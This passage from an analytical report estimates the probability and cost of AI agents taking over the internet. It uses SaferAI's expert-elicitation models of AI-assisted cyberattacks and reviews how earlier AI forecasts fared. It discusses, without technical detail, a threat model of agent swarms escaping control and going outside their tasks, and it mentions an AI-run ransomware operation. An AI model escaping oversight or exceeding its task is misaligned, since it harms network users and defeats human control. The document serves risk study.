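Two steps can also share a cause that the chain leaves out. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be careless or careful. If it is careless, a capable swarm has a 35 per cent chance of getting loose and attacking, and defenders have a 19 per cent chance of failing. If it is careful, the figures are 5 and 1 per cent. The averages are 20 and 10 per cent, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 2 per cent. But the chance of both steps happening is 6.65 per cent in the careless case and 0.05 per cent in the careful one, which averages 3.35 per cent. This raises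 the expected loss from about $3 billion to about $5 billion.

Dependence between steps can also lower the answer, for example if capable agents cause a scare and developers then restrict them. A forecaster can check for dependence by asking whether news about one step would change the estimate for another. For example, if a laboratory announced that a swarm had escaped, most people would also lose some confidence in the laboratory's ability to stop it.

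Splitting an event into many steps tends to make it look too unlikely, because people seldom give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, modelled a ransomware attack on a small company in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The attackers must succeed at nine uncertain steps, from getting in to encrypting the files. Their estimated probabilities range from 50 to 90 per cent, but the product is 6.4 per cent. If each true probability were 1.1 times its estimate, the product would be 15 per cent.

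One remedy is to compare the result with a figure from outside the model. Murray and colleagues calculated that each ten-person gang in their model would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If every ransomware criminal earned at that rate, the world total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. No such total exists for takeovers of the internet, but a forecaster can still estimate the final probability directly before building the chain, and look for the reason if the two estimates differ widely.

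A single chain also covers only one way for the event to happen. The table describes a swarm that attacks unasked, but a government or a criminal gang could order the same attack and cause the same loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore adds up the extra harm from AI over several pathways:

extra harm = Σⱼ (Nⱼ · Pⱼ · hⱼ with AI − Nⱼ · Pⱼ · hⱼ without AI)

For each pathway j, N is the number of attacks, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The subtraction matters for ransomware, which already causes large losses without AI, but hardly at all for a takeover, which has never happened. To find missing pathways, a forecaster can imagine that the takeover has occurred and ask how it happened. If a plausible story skips a step in the chain, the forecaster needs a separate chain for it.

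Finally, an average can hide the worst outcomes. In the middle case, the expected loss of $3 billion combines a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing with a 1 per cent chance of losing $300 billion. The $300 billion may itself be an average. Suppose a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of costing $50 billion and a 10 per cent chance of costing $2.55 trillion. The average is still $300 billion, but 85 per cent of the expected loss comes from the $2.55 trillion outcome, which has an overall probability of one in a thousand.

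Ordinary cyber losses are already skewed. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, puts the median loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, while the costliest tenth of events in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. When the average loss is far above the median, a few extreme cases account for much of the total, so a forecaster should report them separately.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

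Nobody has measured the probabilities in the takeover chain, so they have to come from judgement. SaferAI has tried to make such judgements more systematic for attacks by people who use AI.

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how likely a criminal gang was to complete one step of an attack, creating and installing working malware after tricking its way into a large US company. They gave the experts a baseline of 25 per cent without AI, which came from professional forecasters. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from a set called Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that were the hardest Cybench task its AI could reliably solve.

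The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that had mastered Cybench. If nothing else in the attack changed, the increase to 40 to 65 per cent would multiply the final risk by 1.6 to 2.6. But the evidence is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each task, and they disagreed widely. The study also excluded the answers of two experts who misunderstood the question.

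SaferAI's December 2025 report extended the method to whole attacks. It covers nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of power networks, and spying by a leading state's best hackers. Each scenario has four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks carried out without AI against small companies, this gives 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

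SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the factors in this scenario, and nine took part. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For each factor and level of AI skill, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so SaferAI used simulated experts instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions as five invented specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also answered for the ransomware scenario, so their estimates could be compared with those of the human experts.

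A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers over many runs. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the total is. Drawing every value from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, which accounts for some of the dependence between factors.

The report compares two levels of AI skill. "State of the art" means the best scores available to its researchers in October 2025: 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. "Saturation" means an AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The next table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small companies. Its first four rows use the most likely value of each factor, and the products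 in the AI columns are rough calculations from the published values.

| | Without AI | State of the art, October 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success (nine steps multiplied) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of these four | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |
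| Simulation: most likely total | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| Simulation: 5th to 95th percentile | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Comparing the simulation's $103 million with the $102 million without AI would understate AI's effect. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, which lies well below the product of the best guesses behind it. Comparing products of best guesses throughout suggests that AI had multiplied the annual loss by about 2.5 by late 2025, and would multiply it by nearly six at saturation. Neither multiple is precise, since the top of the simulated range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

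With state-of-the-art AI, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for amateur phishing rose most, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at writing personalized emails and gathering information about targets. For sabotage of a large power company, they predicted that current AI could not help much with the hardest technical work, but that a model that saturated the benchmarks probably could.

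The estimated loss was lower with AI than without it for spying by top state hackers and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which by itself lowered the average. The lower estimates are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

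The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying estimates of gangs, attempts and harm that were each 70 per cent too low would give a total 37 times too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. There is no record of actual losses to show which group was closer, but if the simulated experts were too cautious in this scenario, they were probably too cautious in the others.

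The human experts also disagreed among themselves about what limits ransomware gangs. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining the trade is not technical. The group LockBit, for example, required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old, publicly available ransomware code. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Writing down the estimates at least made such disagreements and mistakes visible.

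Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They thought the results could still help with comparisons, such as choosing which attacks to defend against first.

Research since then has tested and extended the approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, treats SaferAI's work as part of the field's small methodological foundation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated experts on questions with known answers, such as how often AI agents succeed on three hacking benchmarks. Good results would be encouraging, though predicting a benchmark score is quite different from predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was over five years. This method captures extreme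 outcomes directly and avoids multiplying estimates for separate steps, but makes it harder to find out why two experts disagree.

SaferAI's figures do not apply directly to Amodei's forecast. The BountyBench scores were already out of date in 2025 because the benchmark's public ranking did not yet include newer models. AISI's tests show that AI agents have become much better at hacking since then, so the saturation column is probably a better guide to the agents of December 2026. SaferAI's models also assume that defences stay the same and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI.

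More importantly, every scenario has a person behind the attack. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control as well, but there is no past record of a takeover by agents to start from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any new type of attack: the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. For agents that act without being asked, a modeller would have to replace those two numbers with the number of agents running and the share that go outside their task. The summer's incidents provide such shares, but only for security tests with the safeguards off.

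### Why one forecast can support different decisions

People who agree on the chain may still want different figures from it. The next table treats Amodei's window as one year. The 1-in-200-year loss is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-200 chance of happening in a year. The last column uses the earlier example in which a takeover costs either $50 billion or $2.55 trillion.

| | All halved | Middle case | All doubled | Middle case, uneven losses |
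|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover | 0.125% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $0.375 billion | $3 billion | $24 billion | $3 billion |
| 1-in-200-year loss | Zero | $300 billion | $300 billion | $50 billion |
| Worst loss considered | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | $2.55 trillion |

A government might use the expected loss to choose between safety measures. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a takeover. It saves an expected $1.5 billion in the middle case and $12 billion in the doubled case, so it is worth buying in both. In the halved case it saves only $0.19 billion, so the money would be better spent on something else. Halving any of the three probabilities has the same effect on the expected loss, so the government should choose whichever is cheapest to halve.

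An insurer can rely on the expected loss alone only when claims are numerous and largely independent. SaferAI's ransomware scenario without AI involves about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each. If the attacks are unrelated, the total should be fairly steady from year to year, and premiums can cover it. A takeover would bring no claims in most years and then claims from nearly every customer at once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warns that attacks that hit many organisations at once increase this kind of risk for insurers. It says it is unclear whether the newest AI models will help attackers or defenders more.

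Insurers therefore also look at rare, large losses, and European rules require them to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss. A serious weakness of this measure is that it leaves out rarer losses, however large. In the halved case, a takeover is rarer than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss is zero. In the uneven case it is $50 billion, and the insurer could ignore the $2.55 trillion outcome. An insurer would pay only the insured part of these losses, but the measure would have the same weakness.

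A safety regulator may decide that some events must hardly ever happen, whatever their average loss. For example, Murray and colleagues' methodology paper cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

AI companies have set some numerical thresholds, though they measure different things. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI counts malicious use as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Testers could detect that a model had crossed Magic's threshold before any harm occurred. A limit like the one in aviation would also need a maximum probability for the harm.

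Suppose a regulator would accept a takeover of the internet no more than once in 10,000 years. Every case in the table exceeds that limit, even the halved case by more than twelvefold, so the regulator would not need to settle whether the expected loss was $0.4 billion or $24 billion. To argue against intervention, someone would have to show that at least one step in the chain was far less likely than in any of these cases.

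## Checking the method against earlier short-range forecasts

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the takeover chain, so people who disagree about them are relying on judgement. Earlier forecasts help show how far such judgements can be trusted and which kinds of question people usually get wrong.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 per cent of days could forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

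The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones:

score = (p − o)²

The score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best AI model in its sample averaged 0.101 and that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) did better. These averages are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others.

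Forecasters do best on this score by stating what they believe. If an event has a 10 per cent chance, saying 10 per cent gives an average score of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for saying 30 per cent and 0.10 for saying zero. The gap between 0.09 and 0.10 is tiny, which is a problem for rare events. If no takeover of the internet happens by 12 September 2027, someone who gave it 1 per cent will score 0.0001, and someone who gave it 8 per cent will score 0.0064. Both scores will look excellent, even though the second forecast implied eight times the expected loss.

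Amodei, like most of the company leaders whose forecasts appear below, gave no probability, so his forecast cannot receive a Brier score. The only way to check such forecasts is to compare their wording with what happened. Forecasts of a quantity, such as a test score, are easier to check. If people give medians, about half the outcomes should be higher.

### Benchmark results

The best record of earlier forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The table also includes later forecasts for 2026.

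| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | Cybench (hacking puzzles): 62% | End of 2025 | 82% |
| Same | OSWorld (simple computer use): 60% | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Same | RE-Bench (machine-learning research): 1.1 | End of 2025 | 1.13 |
| Same | FrontierMath (hard mathematics): 40% | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs): 88% | End of 2025 | 80.9% |
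| Forecasting Research Institute panel, November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming): 14% | 2026 | At least 33% |
| Same institute, April–May 2026 | Best 80% time horizon: 3 to 3.5 hours | End of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| METR staff, undated | 50% time horizon above 16 hours: 68% likely; above 32 hours: 29% likely | End of 2026 | 17.4 hours by May |
| Ajeya Cotra, 14 January 2026 | 50% time horizon: 24 hours | End of 2026 | 17.4 hours by May |

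The 2025 respondents did well overall. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat high on one and low on two. Their worst miss was on hacking, the skill that matters most here. They expected Cybench scores to rise 27 points from 35 per cent, but the scores rose 47 points. After reading the explanations that some respondents left, Epoch AI suggested that they missed because they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

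Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a person's general view of AI was a poor guide to how well they would forecast the next year. Even good forecasters erred in different directions. Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

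The survey also had questions that can be scored with the Brier formula, on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, but this is another case in which people underestimated a dangerous capability.

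The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. An earlier paper from the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

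A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, which made three different problems in all. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12 to 62 per cent, and 14 per cent is just inside it. The experts may therefore have underestimated the model's ability by less than its score suggests.

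In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate and already looked slow. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

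These forecasts seem certain to have been too low, yet the panel may end up with a nearly perfect result. If METR publishes no reliable figure for models released after April 2026, the last value on record will be 3.1 hours, which is close to every median, even though AI agents have clearly improved since. Nikola polled colleagues at METR, and the 10 to 12 who answered gave an average chance of only about 60 per cent that it would publish a comparable figure, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours. On average, they also gave a 68 per cent chance of a horizon above 16 hours and a 29 per cent chance of one above 32. If the final figure is 17.4 hours, those two averages will score 0.10 and 0.08.

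Cotra, who later helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, changed her mind within weeks. In January her median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours, and the middle 60 per cent of her range ran from 15 to 40 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. Nobody has measured it, so the new guess cannot be checked. She also argued that the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at that length, because a month-long project is often many shorter tasks that a team can share. This matters for a swarm of agents, which could divide up a project in the same way.

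AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it closed on 25 January and covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The accuracy of its forecasts will not be known until the year is over.

### What agents would do at work

Forecasts about work are harder to grade, since there is seldom a published score to look up.

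| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 6 January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true of programming, little sign elsewhere |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 March 2025 | AI "writing 90% of the code", then perhaps "essentially all" of it | June to September 2025, then March 2026 | Missed at first; disputed since |
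| Jason Clinton, Anthropic, April 2025 | Virtual employees on company networks | April 2026 | No agreed test |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed scenario of AI progress | End of 2025 for the first part | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research "intern" | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI doing most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, but the early date has passed |

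Amodei's forecast about code, which looked months ahead and gave a range, is the closest precedent for his forecast about the internet. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to cover all code produced anywhere, and on that reading it failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found it unmet at the six-month mark. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast, the chatbot gave it an F. That grade is weak evidence, but it matched the general opinion. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) found software engineers still sceptical in October.

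A more generous reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the forecast, he in effect claimed that AI already wrote 90 per cent of it, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concluded that this was probably untrue. By January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product was claiming "pretty much 100%" for the company, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a lower figure of more than 80 per cent for the code the company merged in May. The two figures may measure different things, but they leave it unclear whether, more than a year after the forecast, the company had reached 90 per cent.

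In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a writer who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, thought instead that AI might well be producing 90 per cent of new lines of code worldwide, and that Amodei's mistake had been to put it too simply. A count of lines doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build and checking that it runs. So Amodei was too early but right about the direction, and his forecast was vague enough that people can still argue about the rest.

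Altman's forecast is vaguer still. The full sentence, quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), says "we may see", which allows for any outcome. A colleague of Altman's gave examples such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents had not arrived as promised. Observer likewise reports that, among consumer products, AI browsers struggled to find users and a checkout service OpenAI tried with Walmart did poorly. But it also describes enormous advances in coding and research, so a defender of Altman could argue that agents had joined at least the programming workforce.

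Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told Axios that within a year companies would have AI employees with their own memories, roles and network accounts, and warned firms to prepare for the security risks. Many companies now run agents with access to their systems, but whether these count as "employees" depends on how much memory and independence an agent needs to qualify.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defined its goal, an automated intern, as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September it announced that it had built one. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight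 hours. Interns often need help, so the claim is defensible, though a stricter assessor might have rejected it. A company can also work towards its own target, so this forecast differs from one about the wider world.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In April 2025, a small team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. It contains enough numbers for people to check it along the way. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months.

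The individual predictions behind the average varied a lot in accuracy. The team predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons kept up with one version of the team's model but grew at only two-thirds of the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error. The team expected agents to be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to win ordinary users, and that description held up well.

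The overall grade also depends on how the scores are combined. The team averaged by category because nearly half of its 15 predictions were about computing power. The mean score across the individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

In August the team raised its estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and one of its authors uses about 75. Part of the increase may come from the team dropping its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. The team also admitted that the scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as anyone could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted.

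Outsiders have disputed the grades in both directions. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors corrected a critic who had put AI companies' revenue at 80 per cent of the prediction. That figure averaged revenue and company valuations, and revenue alone was ahead of the prediction. Readers of the original grading complained that words such as "frequently" were too vague to grade, and that there was too little data on how much AI speeds up programmers to support a grade.

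In Epoch AI's view, the most striking result of the AI Digest survey was how far respondents underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

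### Warnings of catastrophe on the internet

In August 2002, Staniford and colleagues warned that attackers could seize vast numbers of machines, but gave no deadline. They described worms that could reach most of their targets in minutes, and the Slammer worm did so five months later. They also argued that someone who controlled a million machines could do enormous damage. Criminals have since controlled far more than a million on several occasions, and have mostly used them to make money. The capability arrived sooner than the researchers could have expected, but the damage has been much smaller than such control would allow.

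Researchers who took apart the Conficker worm found that on 1 April 2009 its newest version would start checking a much longer list of web addresses for instructions. News programmes, including CBS's *60 Minutes*, covered the threat in the days before, and some people feared an attack on the internet itself, though many security specialists said that probably nothing much would happen. The infected machines did start checking the longer list on 1 April, but no disruption followed. About a week later, some of them received an update by another route, and criminals then used them to sell fake antivirus software. Researchers could work out from the code what the machines would do on 1 April, but not what the worm's author wanted.

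The warnings that followed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are more recent and cannot yet be fully judged. Anthropic restricted access to the model and warned that other developers would soon have similar hacking tools, and that the consequences could be severe. The first part came true within weeks, when GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. The severe consequences have not followed, though the attack on Hugging Face and a ransomware operation run by an AI agent both took place that summer. In late October, thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that people testing defences had carried out most of the important hacks so far, so there had been no major damage. He did not expect this luck to last. The hack that worried him most was a break-in by such testers to Anthropic's internal messaging system.

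There were more failures in November, and thezvi's *AI #195* comments drily on how often companies assured everyone that these were not attacks. *AI #197* reports that early in December three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity, and that large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid change to stronger encryption. Thezvi was waiting for the facts to become clearer, which is also a reason to wait before scoring the April warnings.

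Eight quiet months are also weak evidence about the danger because the April warnings were mainly about what would happen once such abilities spread beyond careful companies, which depends on anyone being able to download a model that has them. Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, and in August the AI Futures Project's team thought that no Chinese developer yet had a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

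### Where Amodei's forecast belongs

The capability part of Amodei's forecast most resembles the benchmark forecasts, because testers measure hacking skill and it has grown fairly regularly. People who forecast such scores have usually guessed too low, especially for hacking, and AISI's trend projections were also too low. That record is a reason not to dismiss his timeline of 6 to 12 months as hype simply because it is soon.

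The comparison covers only part of the capability, however. To take over the internet and keep it, agents would have to run a long, messy operation against people trying to stop them. That is closer to the tasks in the forecasts about work, where company leaders and the *AI 2027* team mostly named dates that were too early. Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code in six months at the latest. After about seven months, he claimed that AI was writing that share of Anthropic's own code, which Redwood Research disputed, and after ten, the head of the company's coding product claimed it was writing nearly all of it. If his outer limit for the internet slipped in the same proportion as six months to seven, it would move from September to November 2027. If it slipped in the same proportion as six months to ten, it would move to about May 2028. At 75 per cent of the expected pace, it would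 move to January 2028. A correction based on one or two cases isn't very reliable, but a delay that is ordinary for such forecasts would mean the capability arrived after his window.

The forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in losses belongs with the earlier warnings of catastrophe. People who gave those warnings correctly identified a weakness, and often how fast someone could exploit it, but the harm was far smaller than they had feared. This was usually because whoever could do the damage wanted something else, such as money from fake clicks or antivirus sales. That is somewhat reassuring about criminals, who need a working internet to make money, but less so about misaligned agents, whose aims might not depend on one.

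### How much weight the record can bear

Three warnings are so few that even if none led to a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 70 per cent. Counting years gives a tighter limit. No cyber event is known to have cost $200 billion in the 38 years since the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread widely online. That record is compatible with a chance of up to about 9 per cent a year. But capable AI agents did not exist for nearly all of that time, and the disagreement is about whether they change the odds. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting in general.

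Selective memory may distort even this small sample. Conficker's April date is famous because the alarm was vivid and little happened that day, while people soon forget modest warnings that come true. The remedy is to write forecasts down beforehand and grade all of them, as the State of AI Report does every year. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a respectable result for specific claims about the following year, although the same people choose the forecasts and grade them.

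The choice of questions can also bias the results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six AI models when certain scientific advances would appear. On average, every model predicted dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. But the advances were drawn from published work, so all of them had happened. A forecaster who allows for the chance of a long delay will tend to predict dates that are too late for such a list, because it leaves out the advances that never came. Benchmarks may have a similar bias, because people tend to build them for skills that AI is about to acquire.

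Vague wording mostly protects the people who make the forecasts. Altman's "may" and Amodei's unspecified "code" let supporters claim success and critics claim failure on the same facts. Company leaders would have an excellent record if graders always chose the loosest reading, and a dreadful one if they always chose the strictest. The fairest approach is to agree on how to read a forecast before its deadline, which is still possible for the botnet forecast.

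Amodei and Altman also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells coding tools, so a claim that AI will soon write nearly all code is good for its business, and some critics think that frightening claims also advertise the product. That interest could explain why the leaders' dates were early, but not why the AI Futures Project, which sells no models, also expected too much for 2025, or why forecasters of every kind underestimated the companies' revenue. An interest does not make a forecast false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence and to have someone else grade the forecast.

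The hardest objection to answer is that a warning can prevent what it predicts, so a quiet outcome might mean that the warning worked. A coalition blocked most of Conficker's addresses because people had taken the danger seriously, and companies with early access to Mythos Preview could repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Conficker provides a partial check on this objection. Its author got past the blocking on some machines, and petty fraud followed, so prevention was probably not the main reason the internet survived. There is no such check yet for Mythos Preview.

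Amodei wrote his essay to persuade the industry to slow down, so he would be glad to see his forecast fail in this way. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, the test results will help show whether one was prevented or the forecast was mistaken. If agents could hold a large, defended network in a test, and only tighter controls had kept them off the live internet, that would suggest he had been right about the danger. If they still could not hold such a network, and no pause in development explained why, he would have been wrong about the date.
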